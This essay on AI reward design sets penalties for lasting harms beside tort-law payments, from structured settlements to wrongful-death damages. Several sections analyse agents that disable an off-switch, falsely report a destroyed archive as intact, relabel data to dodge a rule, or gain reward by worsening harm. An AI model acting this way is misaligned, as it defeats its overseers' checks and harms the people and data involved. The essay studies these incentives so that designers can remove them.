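Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating the future. From the state after the action and from the baseline state, they work out what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, and they add up the discounted differences. If the vase would break two steps later and stay broken, the deviation by the unreachability measure is

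(1 − γ)(γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + …) = γ²

or 0.98 at γ = 0.99. Apart from the factor 1 − γ, this is the calculation that turns an ongoing cost into a one-time penalty, except that the simulation has to predict when the cost will begin.

Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be without a simulation. In one task, a person is about to switch the agent off, and the agent can disable the switch during the first two steps. When disabling the switch is compared with waiting for one step, the penalty is only 1, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. If the comparison were with being switched off, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their γ of 0.996. Their agent without a simulation disabled the switch.

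Even with a perfect simulation, the agent can have no reason to prevent a harm for which it has already been penalized. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to a shop. When it opens the front door, the simulation predicts that the wind will blow in and knock over a vase, so the agent is penalized immediately. It could save the vase by closing the door behind it, but it leaves the door open because the stepwise baseline now includes a broken vase and closing the door would not reverse the penalty.

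Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend going back to a comparison with the agent never having acted. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but may also give it a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, draw a distinction that neither baseline captures, between undoing a means and undoing the goal itself. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the rescue.

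One proposed solution is to allow offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays completed, to give it a reason to leave the rescued vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other side effects. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that the problem of offsetting is still unsolved.

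The problem is easier for a designer who can specify the harm. If the flag is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise, putting the vase back on the belt leads to a penalty and closing the door avoids one. The designer can penalize the agent when the vase breaks and let it learn which earlier actions cause that. But the designer has to anticipate the harm, which the automatic measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

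### The second harm

A penalty that has already reached its maximum gives the agent no reason to limit the damage. In one task from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, but on a slightly longer route it pushes the box to the right and can push it back afterward.

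Neither route can be reversed completely, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum of 1 whichever way the box moves, and the agent took the short route under all three baselines. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led to near-perfect scores, because many more states become unreachable when the box is in the corner.

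The same fault appeared in the 2020 experiments when a task required irreversible steps. The agent had to collect coins, which disappear when collected, with boxes in the way. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the start lost that reward as soon as it took a coin, so it jammed every box against a wall, both in a version with two boxes and in one with three. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. With the exact form of this reward, the agent jammed no boxes in the two-box version, but the program ran out of memory with three. With a neural-network approximation, the agent jammed about 0.5 boxes per run with two boxes and 1.0 with three.

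With a single harm flag, neither a one-time nor an ongoing penalty discourages the agent from repeating the harm. Destroying one archive sets the flag to 1, its maximum. Destroying a second archive therefore doesn't increase the ongoing penalty or trigger another one-time penalty.

Real agents cause harms in quick succession. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 42 of 695 failures as having no effective repair. In one incident it describes, an alignment director at Meta saw an agent start deleting her Gmail inbox and couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, more than 200 emails were gone. If the designer set the penalty for a deleted email at 0.5, a single flag would give a total penalty of 0.5 for the incident, while a count of deleted emails would give more than 100.

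Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan gave their merchant agent a rule against entering dangerous areas. Their software marked the rule as broken at the first violation, and without a correction the merchant would have kept incurring the same punishment whatever it did next. They made the software reset after each violation, and the merchant then avoided a second dangerous area that it could go around. For rules that require something to remain true, the software resets only to the previous step, so the penalty recurs for as long as the violation lasts. Their method thus uses a one-time penalty for an act and an ongoing one for a condition.

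A designer who knows what the agent could destroy can give each item its own flag. If the penalty for losing an archive is 100, losing three brings a total penalty of 300, deleting an already empty volume adds nothing, and restoring one archive gives back only the 100 for that archive. The flags should track the data rather than the files, because deleting one of two identical copies may do little harm, while deleting the last copy loses everything.

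A count is more practical when the items are too numerous to list, as with emails. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) checks whether violations remain unrepaired by comparing the number of repairs with the number of violations. If a reward is based on these totals, an agent could restore the same email twice and receive credit for one that is still missing. A count also gives losing an email the same weight as losing an archive. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often harm occurs separately from the size of the loss, which would at least reveal a policy that rarely causes harm but causes very large losses when it does. Harms of different severity need different weights, and the agent must also lose reward when it moves from a lesser harm to a worse one.

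Separate penalties take more effort to set. Neufeld et al., in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each rule as a distinct objective and calculate the weights needed to rank the rules by priority. For just two rules in a small environment, this took up to 256 GB of memory. The later Pac-Man work instead tried 100 penalty settings for each set of rules. With only the rule against eating ghosts, the agent ate 0.009 ghosts per game, down from 3.7. The average score also fell, from 1,490 to 869, partly because ghosts are worth 200 points each.

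### Measuring the harm and hiding it

An agent responds to the harm the designer measures, which may differ from the harm it caused. Turner and colleagues warn against giving an agent a reason to "artificially reduce the measured penalty", which it could do, for example, by concealing the damage.

Under an ongoing penalty, the designer has to keep checking whether the archive exists, and the agent has a lasting reason to interfere with the check. At γ = 0.99 in an endless run, falsely reporting that the archive is intact spares the agent 100 in discounted future penalties, even if it starts a thousand steps after the harm. Under a one-time penalty of 100 with no refund, a false report helps the agent only until the designer detects the loss, which can take up to 50 steps if the check runs every 50 steps.

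Adding a refund brings the lasting motive back, because the agent can now gain 100 by making a destroyed archive look restored. This follows because the two schemes are equivalent for any change that switches the flag back, honest or not. If restoring the archive subtracts 20 from the agent's reward and deceiving the check subtracts 5, the agent does best by deceiving the check. A refund therefore needs stronger verification than the original penalty did. For example, a person or a system that the agent can't alter could compare the restored data with a record made before the loss.

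Accidental measurement errors also affect the schemes differently. Suppose the check wrongly reports a missing archive on 0.1% of steps, which gives a 39% chance of at least one false alarm over 500 steps. Under an ongoing penalty, each false alarm subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and the penalty stops at the next correct check. Under a one-time penalty with no refund, a false alarm subtracts 100. If the designer has also made the flag permanent because the harm is irreversible, a real deletion after the first false alarm adds no further penalty.

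An agent may also escape a penalty by changing whether the rule applies, for instance by relabelling the archive as temporary data before deleting it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls this norm avoidance. It trains a separate estimate of how likely each action is to stop a rule from applying. It holds the agent responsible when another available action would have made that less likely, but not when outside events stop the rule from applying. The designer could therefore penalize the agent for relabelling the archive, before anything has been deleted.

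## Lump sums, structured settlements and the payer's incentives

Courts have dealt with lasting harm for much longer than reward designers have, and they usually make the defendant pay for it once. When a careless driver disables someone, the court adds the victim's losses so far to its estimate of future losses and orders a single payment, known as a lump sum. LSU Law's *Lump Sum Payments* explains that this payment is final, so the victim can't claim more if the injury has unforeseen consequences, and the defendant can't get a refund if the victim doesn't need all the money. In 1701, an English court applied this rule to a man who lost part of his skull after he had already recovered damages for a beating, telling him he shouldn't have been so hasty.

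For the defendant, a lump sum is a one-time penalty with no refund. The main alternative is periodic payments to the victim, often for life. Lawyers mostly debate which form is better for the victim, but a reward designer can learn more from how each form affects the party that caused the harm, because that party corresponds to the agent.

### From lump sums to payments for life

A lump sum depends on forecasts of how long the victim will live and what care will cost. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *Periodical Payments for Future Pecuniary Loss in Personal Injury Cases* (2018) quotes the British judge Lord Scarman, who said the only certainty was that the future would prove such an award "either too high or too low".

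In the United States, the usual alternative is a structured settlement, in which the two sides agree that the victim will receive periodic payments. The defendant typically pays a sum to a specialist company, which uses it to buy an annuity from a life insurer that pays the victim a regular income. In 1982, Congress confirmed that victims owe no tax on this income, including the part from investment growth. A victim who invests a lump sum does owe tax on the growth. *Periodic Payment of Damages for Personal Injury* (Plant, 1984) reports one practitioner's estimate that settlements and awards payable over time grew from $70 million in 1980 to $1 billion in 1982.

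Some American statutes also let a court order periodic payments. According to *Hrimnak v. Watkins* (1995), California's medical malpractice law allows them for future damages above $50,000 and ends them if the victim dies.

In Britain, either side could once block payments over time by objecting. The Courts Act 2003 removed this veto by amending the Damages Act 1996, and since 2005 judges have been able to order periodical payments for future financial losses even if neither side wants them. Lewis (2006), in *The Politics and Economics of Tort Law*, explains how this changed the calculation. Under a structured settlement, the parties worked out a lump sum, then saw how much income it would buy. Under an order, the judge decides what the victim needs each year, and the payer must provide it, adjusted for inflation, for as long as the victim lives, whatever the total cost.

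These orders adapt to events only in limited ways. A judge can allow a later change only if the court identifies in advance how the victim's condition might get worse or better. The judge can also schedule an increase for a fixed date, such as when an ageing parent will probably stop providing care, but the increase happens even if the parent is still providing it. A similar power to reopen lump sums has existed since 1985, but Lewis counts only 450 uses of it over three years in which two million claims settled. An ongoing penalty tied to a harm flag follows the harm much more closely, because it stops on the step when the flag changes.

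### Who bears the risk

The two forms of payment place the same risks on different people:

| What happens | After a lump sum | With payments for life |
|---|---|---|
| The victim outlives the forecast | The victim may run out of money | The payer owes more |
| The victim dies early | The heirs keep the surplus | The payer stops paying |
| The payer goes bankrupt | The victim already has the money | Payments stop unless someone guarantees them |
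| Years pass | Nobody has anything left to administer | Someone has to keep the file open |

In its final report of the same name (2023), the Hong Kong commission concluded that payments over time are in principle the better way to compensate large future losses, because they put these risks on the wrongdoer. Of the 24 responses to that question, 16 agreed and four disagreed. All four objectors had an insurance or similar background. Hong Kong's insurers argued that cases would drag on, that they would have to hold larger reserves, and that they might offer higher lump sums to be rid of a claim. The commission accepted that costs would rise. According to RTHK's *Changes urged for personal injury compensation law* (2023), it proposed limiting the orders to people whose permanent disability leaves them needing long-term help with most daily activities.

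Another common argument is that victims squander lump sums. Plant repeats a claim that 90% of them have spent everything within five years. Babener (2009), in *Justifying the Structured Settlement Tax Subsidy*, looked for the study behind this figure and found none. Plant had taken it from a magazine article, whose only source was a 1978 newspaper piece in which a life insurance underwriter mentioned unnamed industry studies. Four studies that others had cited as evidence of squandering were weak or hard to apply to modern American victims, while several from Britain, Australia and Canada suggested that people mostly used the money sensibly. Babener concludes that the claim is unproven, but people who work in the industry still widely believe it.

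How the victim uses a lump sum doesn't affect the payer's incentives, because the defendant has lost the same amount whether the victim invests it or gambles it away. The victim's lifespan does matter to the payer, and parties seem to take it into account when they settle. Born and Puelz (2016), in *Are Preferences for Structured Settlements Consistent with the Loss-Minimization Objective of Tort Law?*, examined a large sample of closed insurance claims in Texas. Structured settlements were more likely when damages were high and when it was harder to predict how long the victim would live or what the victim would need. They were less likely when economic losses made up a larger share of the total. These findings are about how people settle after an injury, so they don't show which form of payment makes defendants more careful beforehand.

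### When the payer is charged

Payments for life give the payer a financial interest in the victim's early death. Suppose a defendant owes £100,000 a year and expects to pay it for another 35 years. Discounted at 2.5% a year, the remaining payments are worth about £2.3 million. The defendant saves all of that if the victim dies today, but would save nothing if they had already paid a lump sum.

Buying an annuity moves this interest to someone else. In *Tort Law in Practice*, Lewis describes the first structured settlement that a British judge approved for a UK resident, in 1989. Catherine Kelly, a 22-year-old nurse, had suffered catastrophic brain damage in a car accident, and doctors gave a compromise estimate that she would live about 20 more years. Most of her damages went into an annuity. The life insurer priced it as if she were 35 years older, which greatly increased the income it paid.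 Ten years later, her father said that doctors would now give her another 20 or 30 years. On certain assumptions about investment, a lump sum would have run out within twelve years.

The annuity was to last for Kelly's lifetime or for ten years, whichever was longer, so nobody would have saved money if she had died in the first ten years. Similarly, if an ongoing penalty would otherwise end when an injured person dies, a designer can make it continue afterwards so that the agent can't reduce it by causing the death.

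A defendant who buys an annuity for the victim pays once, even though the victim receives a stream of payments. The victim's payment schedule doesn't affect the defendant's incentives, which depend on when and how much the defendant pays. *Decoupling Liability*, an economic analysis of lawsuits, similarly separates what the defendant pays from what the victim receives. The defendant's payment determines how much care the defendant takes, while the victim's award affects whether the victim sues. The analysis therefore recommends setting the defendant's payment as high as possible and choosing the victim's award separately.

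Britain's National Health Service (NHS), by contrast, makes the periodic payments out of its own budget. Lewis cites a forecast that the 2003 reform could save it up to £245 million of the £330 million it would otherwise have paid on its larger claims in the first year. The annual saving would shrink as old claims accumulated, and after 24 years the NHS would be paying out more each year than under lump sums. Lewis argues that the Treasury and the Department of Health pushed the reform through to get these early savings. Officials who have to balance this year's budget are like an agent close to its deadline, because most of the charges arrive after the period they care about.

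The Irish state had the opposite incentive. Whelan and Hally (2020), in *Compensation for wrongful injury in Ireland*, argue that lump sums there are too small to cover victims' losses, which gives the state a reason to keep paying them and hinders a law on properly indexed periodic payments. In both countries, the state seems to have favoured whichever form cost it less.

### The cement plant

When a harm is still going on, a single payment can remove the reason to stop it. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), a case in the New York Court of Appeals, dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany damaged neighbouring land. Under New York's existing rule, the neighbours were entitled to an injunction, which would have shut the plant. But the company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there, while the trial court had put the total permanent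 damage to the neighbours at $185,000.

The trial court had refused an injunction and awarded damages only for the harm so far, so the neighbours could have sued again as more harm occurred. To settle the matter for good, the Court of Appeals ordered an injunction that would lapse once the company paid for all past and future damage to the neighbours' property. After that, neither the neighbours nor later buyers of their land could sue over the damage again.

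Judge Jasen dissented. He said the decision amounted to "licensing a continuing wrong" and argued that once the company had paid, it would have no incentive to reduce the pollution. He would have given the company 18 months to fix the problem or face an injunction. The majority thought the risk of paying permanent damages would encourage cement companies to look for cleaner methods.

Both arguments can be right, because a company has a reason to avoid the charge until it pays but can't get the money back afterward. At 5% interest, $185,000 is equivalent to $9,250 a year. If the plant had owed that amount each year for as long as the nuisance lasted, it would have saved money by installing equipment that ended the nuisance for less than $9,250 a year. The same equipment would save it nothing after a single payment, because it would have no further charges to avoid.

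Still, the form of payment may have made little practical difference. The damages came to 0.4% of the investment in the plant and covered only seven plaintiffs, although Jasen pointed out that the dust also threatened public health. The trial court had found that the plant already used the most modern dust controls available. Saving $9,250 a year would probably not have covered the cost of inventing better ones.

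California's courts have tried to match the form of payment to whether the harm can be stopped. In *Spaulding v. Cameron* (1952), a case decided by the Supreme Court of California, a landowner had levelled hilltops and dumped the loose earth on a slope. Heavy rain washed mud down around a neighbour's house. The trial court awarded $2,732.29 for the physical damage and another $24,000 because the threat of more mud had lowered the value of the house. It also ordered the landowner to remove the earth or make it safe.

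The higher court upheld the first award but ruled that the neighbour couldn't have both the $24,000 and the order. If the landowner removed the danger, the house would regain its value, and the neighbour would have been compensated twice. The court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the nuisance was permanent. If it was, the neighbour should receive the full loss in value at once; otherwise, the landowner should have to fix it and pay for the temporary loss. A designer who penalizes an agent 100 for destroying an archive and then 1 on every later step makes the same mistake as the trial court. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties total 199 for a loss valued at 100.

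In difficult cases, nobody knows whether the nuisance will end. If the victim sues only for past damage and a later court decides that the nuisance was permanent, the victim may be unable to recover the rest. California therefore lets the victim choose whether to treat the nuisance as permanent or continuing. A defendant who has no right to continue the nuisance and is able to stop it can't object to a series of lawsuits, each covering the damage since the last. These lawsuits work much like an ongoing penalty, and they suit a harm that may turn out to be reversible, because the payments end when the harm does.

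### The courts' discount rate

Courts convert a yearly loss into a lump sum with the same arithmetic that converts an ongoing penalty into a one-time penalty. They multiply the yearly loss by a multiplier, which is lower than the number of years because the victim can invest the money before needing it. The discount rate is the return, after tax and inflation, that the court assumes the victim will earn. A rate of r corresponds to a yearly discount factor of γ = 1/(1 + r).

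*Periodical payments awards and the transfer of risk* (2009) gives the British rate as 2.5% from June 2001. England and Wales cut it to −0.75% in 2017, raised it to −0.25% in 2019, and have used 0.5% since January 2025. The table shows the lump sum for a loss of £100,000 at the end of each year for 40 years.

| Rate | In force from | Yearly γ | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2001 | 0.976 | £2.51 million |
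| −0.75% | 2017 | 1.008 | £4.69 million |
| −0.25% | 2019 | 1.003 | £4.21 million |
| 0.5% | 2025 | 0.995 | £3.62 million |

A negative rate means the court expects a cautious investor's money to lose value after tax and inflation. The discount factor is then above 1, so a loss in 40 years counts for more than the same loss today. An endless stream of losses would have no finite value, so the formula c/(1 − γ) would not apply. Courts can still calculate a lump sum because they assume a limited lifespan.

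The 2017 change raised the charge for this injury by 87%, although the injury was no worse. Some precautions that had been slightly too expensive became worthwhile for a hospital or driver facing lump sums. A payer already making yearly payments of £100,000 still owed the same amount each year.

The conversion also goes wrong if the official rate differs from the return people can get. In 2005 the official rate was 2.5%, but the British government was issuing inflation-linked bonds at 1.25%. Insurers needed such bonds to back inflation-linked annuities, and few companies sold annuities to accident victims at all. Lewis reports one private settlement in which a lump sum would have used a multiplier of 29, but an annuity providing the same yearly payments cost the equivalent of 45, which raised the cost of the future losses by 55%. Claimants could use this gap to bargain, by threatening to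 ask for a periodical payments order unless the insurer offered a larger lump sum.

Defendants have sometimes tried to gain from converting a lump sum into instalments by discounting the award twice. In *Salgado v. County of Los Angeles*, a trial court let $61,785 fund a stream of payments for non-financial harm, although the award was worth $240,000 as an immediate lump sum. The Supreme Court of California held that the instalments had to be worth the full $240,000, so they should add up to what that sum would have yielded if prudently invested.

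The Texas Medical Association's *Taking Their Lumps?* describes a similar accusation in a dispute over a $3 million award. The plaintiffs complained that a Texas nursing facility wanted to keep the money and pay it out over 12 years without interest. At an interest rate of 4%, payments of $250,000 a year for 12 years are worth only about $2.35 million. A reward designer who splits a penalty of 100 into 100 charges of 1 makes the same error, because at γ = 0.99 those charges are worth 63.

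### Payers who can't pay

The threat of damages deters people only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a company with assets of £1 million runs a 2% risk of causing £10 million of harm, and a precaution costing £50,000 would halve that risk. The precaution prevents £100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But the company can't lose more than £1 million, so the precaution saves it only £10,000 on average, and the company does better without it. Raising the damages to £20 million wouldn't change its decision. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

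Periodic payments can draw on money the payer hasn't earned yet, but they also give it years to go bankrupt or move its assets. LSU Law's *Structured Settlements* calls the defendant's future solvency the most serious problem with paying over time. The usual remedy is to make the defendant buy an annuity from another company immediately. British judges can order periodic payments only if the payments are "reasonably secure", for example because a public body owes them or a compensation scheme would take over from a failed insurer. Hong Kong's insurers objected that they had no adequate equivalent, since a proposed protection fund would pay at most HK$1 million per case.

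An agent has no bank balance to exhaust, and a designer can make a penalty as large as they like. However, an agent can escape an ongoing penalty by ending its run, much as a company can escape its debts by going out of business. The closing charge described earlier works like a compulsory annuity, because it applies the rest of the penalty before the run ends. Limiting how negative any single reward can be also recreates the judgment-proof problem. If the lower limit is −100, a penalty of 5,000 deters the agent no more than a penalty of 100.

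### Where the analogy fails

Courts award damages to compensate victims as well as to deter wrongdoers, so they base the amount on the victim's loss. Much of the case for periodic payments is that they match that loss better than a lump sum does. In reward design, nobody receives the reward that an agent loses, so the designer, unlike a judge, can choose the size and timing of a penalty purely for their effect on the agent's behaviour.

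Unlike archives, victims respond to incentives. If payments fall when a victim recovers, the victim has less reason to recover, or at least to show it. British law long avoided such reductions for this reason. The newer orders allow them when the court has foreseen an improvement, and Lewis notes that victims might then have to put up with the payer spying on them.

The person who caused the harm often doesn't pay the damages. For British claims that led to awards above £100,000 in 2001–02, liability insurers paid about £2.26 billion and the NHS about £0.4 billion. An insured driver mainly pays through higher premiums, and the driver who injured Catherine Kelly died in the accident. An agent trained by reward bears the whole penalty, so the form of the penalty may affect its behaviour more than the form of damages affects a driver's.

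Criminal law also deters payers from acting on a bad incentive. A defendant who could save £2.3 million by killing a victim would still face prosecution for murder, and most people would be horrified by the idea anyway. An agent has no such deterrent unless the designer provides one. If its penalty for injuring someone stops when that person dies, and the death doesn't carry a large enough penalty of its own, the agent can increase its return by killing the person.

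## Wrongful-death damages and harms of different severity

An agent in the archive example can have an incentive like the one to kill an injured person. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 1 per step while the archive is damaged, which adds up to 100 at γ = 0.99, but a one-time penalty of only 50 for destroying it. Suppose also that the per-step penalty stops once the archive is gone. A designer can easily make this mistake in code, because a check that counts corrupted files will find none on an empty disk. Once the agent has damaged the archive, destroying it reduces the remaining penalty from 100 to 50.

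Either penalty might look reasonable on its own. Similarly, Williams (2016) argues in *Dead Children* that damages of $10,000 for a broken leg may seem to take the injury seriously, but not if the award for broken toes is $1 million.

The small penalty for destruction also weakens the penalty for damage, because the agent can plan to damage the archive and destroy it on the next step, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. A shortcut that gains 60 and is certain to damage the archive is then worth taking, although the designer intended a penalty of 100 for the damage.

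### Why death has been cheaper than injury

Under English common law, nobody could once claim damages for another person's death. In *Baker v. Bolton* (1808), a stagecoach overturned, bruising a passenger and injuring his wife, who died about a month later. The judge told the jury that the husband could recover damages for the loss of her company only up to her death. The damages the coach owners owed for that loss stopped growing when she died, much as the per-step penalty stops when the agent destroys the archive.

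Lord Campbell's Act of 1846 gave close relatives in England a claim for wrongful death, and many American states passed similar laws. Wrongful-death statutes let dependents recover the support they have lost, while survival statutes let the victim's estate recover losses from before the death, such as medical bills and missed earnings (Posner and Sunstein, *Dollars and Death*, 2004).

Most states still award no damages for the loss of life itself. If the victim had no future income, spouse or dependents and died without pain, the defendant ordinarily owes nothing or only funeral costs. This can apply to retired people living on savings, to unemployed people and, in some states, to children. If the same victim had survived with severe brain damage, the defendant could have owed the cost of decades of medical treatment and care. In 2004, only five states allowed damages for the pleasures of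 life that a dead victim had lost.

In practice, juries have a lot of discretion and often award more than the formal rules suggest. In a sample of American cases from 2001, Posner and Sunstein found a mean award for loss of life of about $3.8 million and a median of $961,000. A less systematic collection of cases included awards of $18.2 million after a car accident and $10,000 for a 77-year-old killed in a collision involving a train.

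Most injuries lead to far lower damages than a death does. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, cites research by Hensler and colleagues that put the average payment to accident victims at $11,173. Damages for a death are lower only when compared with those for the most serious injuries, and mainly when nobody depended on the victim's income.

### What a death should cost

Posner and Sunstein compare these awards with the values that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The agencies derive these values mostly from wages. If workers want an extra $600 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 of them receive $6 million for one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and most agencies had settled on $5 million to $6.5 million. A company that weighs precautions against a typical award of under $1 million will therefore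 skip many that an agency would consider worthwhile. Posner and Sunstein want damages to include the victim's own loss and the relatives' grief. They estimate that this change would at least double the average award.

Arlen also concludes that damages for death are too low to deter properly. No payment after a death can compensate the person who died, so she bases damages on what people would accept beforehand. She divides the total amount that everyone exposed to a risk would demand for bearing it by the expected number of deaths. Estimates in the research she reviews were roughly $3 million to $6 million per death, and actual awards rarely exceeded them.

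These estimates vary a lot. Arlen cites findings that workers in high-risk jobs value their lives at $1 million or less, while those in very safe jobs may value theirs at $10 million or more.

Smaller damages can also be enough if a defendant pays only when careless. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a death from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A company that pays for every death will take the precaution only if damages exceed $1 million. If the company pays only when it has skipped the precaution, taking it removes the whole 3-in-1,000 risk of paying, so damages of about $333,000 are enough. These smaller damages are no longer enough if courts make careless companies pay only for the deaths their carelessness caused. A reward penalty usually works like the rule that makes a company pay for every death, because the agent loses reward whenever the harm happens, however careful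 it was.

Economists also disagree about how much of the money the family should receive. If someone wrecks a $20,000 car, paying $20,000 both replaces the car and makes the driver bear the full loss. After a death, a single amount may not serve both purposes. People with no heirs would have little reason to insure their own lives, because they would rather have the money while alive. Viscusi (2019), in *Identifying the Legitimate Role of the Value of a Statistical Life*, concludes that damages based on that value can deter efficiently but provide more insurance than is efficient in death cases. Visscher (2008), in *Tort Damages*, writes that the prospect of millions might give relatives bad incentives.

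Courts could set the defendant's payment and the family's award separately, with the state keeping the difference. Critics object that the two sides could settle privately to avoid the state's share. According to Arlen, Steven Shavell replied that courts could refuse to enforce unregistered settlements.

### A disputed claim about drivers in China

In 2015 Geoffrey Sant, who teaches at Fordham Law School, claimed in *Slate* that some drivers in China deliberately kill pedestrians they have hit, to avoid paying for lifelong care. According to his figures, quoted in Patheos' *Total driving depravity*, compensation for a death typically ranged from $30,000 to $50,000 and ended the matter, while lifetime care for a disabled survivor could cost millions. This is the same incentive as in the archive example, but there is little evidence that drivers often act on it.

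The fact-checking site Snopes found the claim weakly supported. Sant had cited six killings recorded on video over roughly a decade, and Snopes judged that at least two were misrepresented or lacked a supporting source. Video can show that a driver ran over someone repeatedly, but not whether the driver was thinking about damages or panicking. In one of Sant's cases, the driver said he had mistaken a 64-year-old woman for a trash bag, and the court convicted him of negligence instead of intentional homicide. Sant also quoted a Chinese saying that it is better to hit and kill than to hit and injure, but Snopes notes that people in many countries, including the United States, say similar things.

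Snopes found no articles in which a Chinese driver admitted to such a killing. However, The China Project's *The laws that prompt motorists to kill injured accident victims* (2018) describes a 2006 case in Sichuan in which a driver ran over a three-year-old boy twice. He first said he had been trying to free the boy from the wheels but later confessed to intentional murder, though the confession doesn't establish that he killed the boy to save money.

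Sant defended his article in a South China Morning Post interview, *Do some Chinese drivers prefer to kill than just injure pedestrians*. He said that by "fairly common" he meant a new allegation surfaced about once a month. He assumed that at least half of all cases went undiscovered, which would mean one every couple of weeks, but he had no way to check this. He noted that China had four injury accidents for every fatal one, compared with about 70 in the United States. He attributed most of that difference to less seat-belt use, more drunk driving and more dangerous driving in China.

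A 2013 Chinese editorial that Sant cites raised the objection from criminal law. It warned drivers to expect to be caught and said that murder is punished far more severely than accidentally injuring someone. Saving on damages could therefore tempt only a driver who expected to pass the killing off as an accident.

Research on Chinese traffic cases suggests that a death can cost a driver less than a severe injury, but that Sant's figures were too low for a typical death. Yan and Faure (2020), in *The Effectiveness of the Road Traffic Liability System in China*, explain that courts used 20 years of average local income to calculate compensation for both death and disability when the victim was under 60. A survivor could also claim for medical treatment and nursing. They put the average total compensation after a fatal accident at 802,000 yuan (about $125,000), with insurers paying around 70%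 of it.

Limits on compulsory insurance could make the gap much wider for a driver. From 2008 to 2020, these policies paid up to 110,000 yuan for death or disability but only 10,000 for medical expenses. *Ordinary Tort Litigation in China* (Liebman, 2020) gives the standard compensation for the death of a rural resident of Hubei province in 2009 as 93,120 yuan, which a compulsory policy could cover in full. If the victim survived and needed treatment costing 100,000 yuan, a driver who was wholly at fault and had no other insurance would owe 90,000 yuan.

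Liebman examined 336 injury and death cases from one county court in Hubei. Plaintiffs received some compensation in all but three, and the court sometimes stretched the law to ensure this, so killing a victim was not a reliable way to avoid paying. But injury claims could grow. After one injured man settled with a truck driver for 12,000 yuan, the court ordered the driver to pay another 302,000 because the settlement had misjudged the man's injuries. The family of an elderly pedestrian killed in another case received only 29,000 yuan.

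Many defendants never pay in full. Yan and Faure cite a report from a Nanjing court that only 47% of judgments were fully enforced between 2010 and 2012. A driver who won't pay damages for either an injury or a death saves no money by killing the victim. These studies help show what drivers owed, but not why any driver ran someone over.

The rules have changed since Sant wrote. In September 2020, regulators raised the total limit on compulsory insurance from 122,000 yuan to 200,000, although the limit for medical expenses rose only to 18,000. Since May 2022, courts have used urban incomes to calculate compensation for rural victims too. This raises compensation for both deaths and disabilities in the same way, so it doesn't remove the extra cost of a survivor's care.

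Sant proposed raising compensation for death until it was close to the most a driver could owe for crippling someone. A reward designer can apply the same idea more precisely.

### Making the worse harm cost more

Suppose the lesser harm costs c₁ on every step. Let D be the present value of all the penalties that follow if the agent moves to the worse state. If the agent leaves things as they are, it loses c₁/(1 − γ) in total. If it makes them worse, it loses D instead. It therefore has no reason to make them worse as long as

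D ≥ c₁/(1 − γ)

The penalty for the worse harm should be greater than the present value of the ongoing penalties it ends. For the archive, D should be above 100, because at exactly 100 the agent is indifferent between destroying the damaged archive and leaving it alone. If destroying it would also free disk space worth 20 in task reward, D has to be above 120.

The agent's incentive to destroy a damaged archive depends on how long the penalties for damage would otherwise continue. If the run has a deadline and no closing charge, the remaining penalties for damage add up to more than 50 only when at least 69 steps are left, so the incentive exists early in the run but not near the end. If the designer adds a closing charge for damage but not for destruction, the incentive lasts until the final step.

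The per-step penalty k(s), used earlier to calculate refunds for partial recovery, satisfies the condition if it rises with severity. Suppose k is 0 for an intact archive, 1 for a damaged one and 1.5 for a destroyed one. Destroying a damaged archive then replaces a stream of penalties worth 100 with one worth 150.

The same ongoing penalties define a potential, Φ(s) = −k(s)/(1 − γ), which is 0 for an intact archive, −100 for a damaged one and −150 for a destroyed one. Converting the ongoing penalties with this potential, as before, gives a one-time penalty of Φ(s) − Φ(s′) for each move from s to s′. The penalty is 100 for damaging an intact archive, another 50 for then destroying it, and 150 for destroying an intact archive directly. Every move to a worse state has a positive penalty because the potential falls as the harm gets worse.

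| What the agent does | Total under the original penalties | Total when k rises with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Damages the archive and leaves it | 100 | 100 |
| Damages it, then destroys it one step later | 50.5 | 149.5 |
| Destroys it outright | 50 | 150 |

A penalty of 50 for destroying a damaged archive therefore works if the agent has already received a one-time penalty of 100 for the damage. It fails in the original scheme because the agent has received only part of the penalty for the damage by then, and destroying the archive cancels the rest.

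The designer has to calculate the penalties from the severity costs. Adding a shaping term to the original reward wouldn't help, because shaping preserves the best policy, which under that reward is to destroy a damaged archive.

### Why valuing each harm separately isn't enough

A designer might value each harm carefully and still rank the harms in the wrong order. Visscher discusses measuring harm in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in perfect health counts as 1 and death as 0. In his example, a year in perfect health is worth $100,000. The victim would have lived another 20 years at a quality of 0.8, so the death costs $1.6 million. He stresses that courts would need much more research before using such figures.

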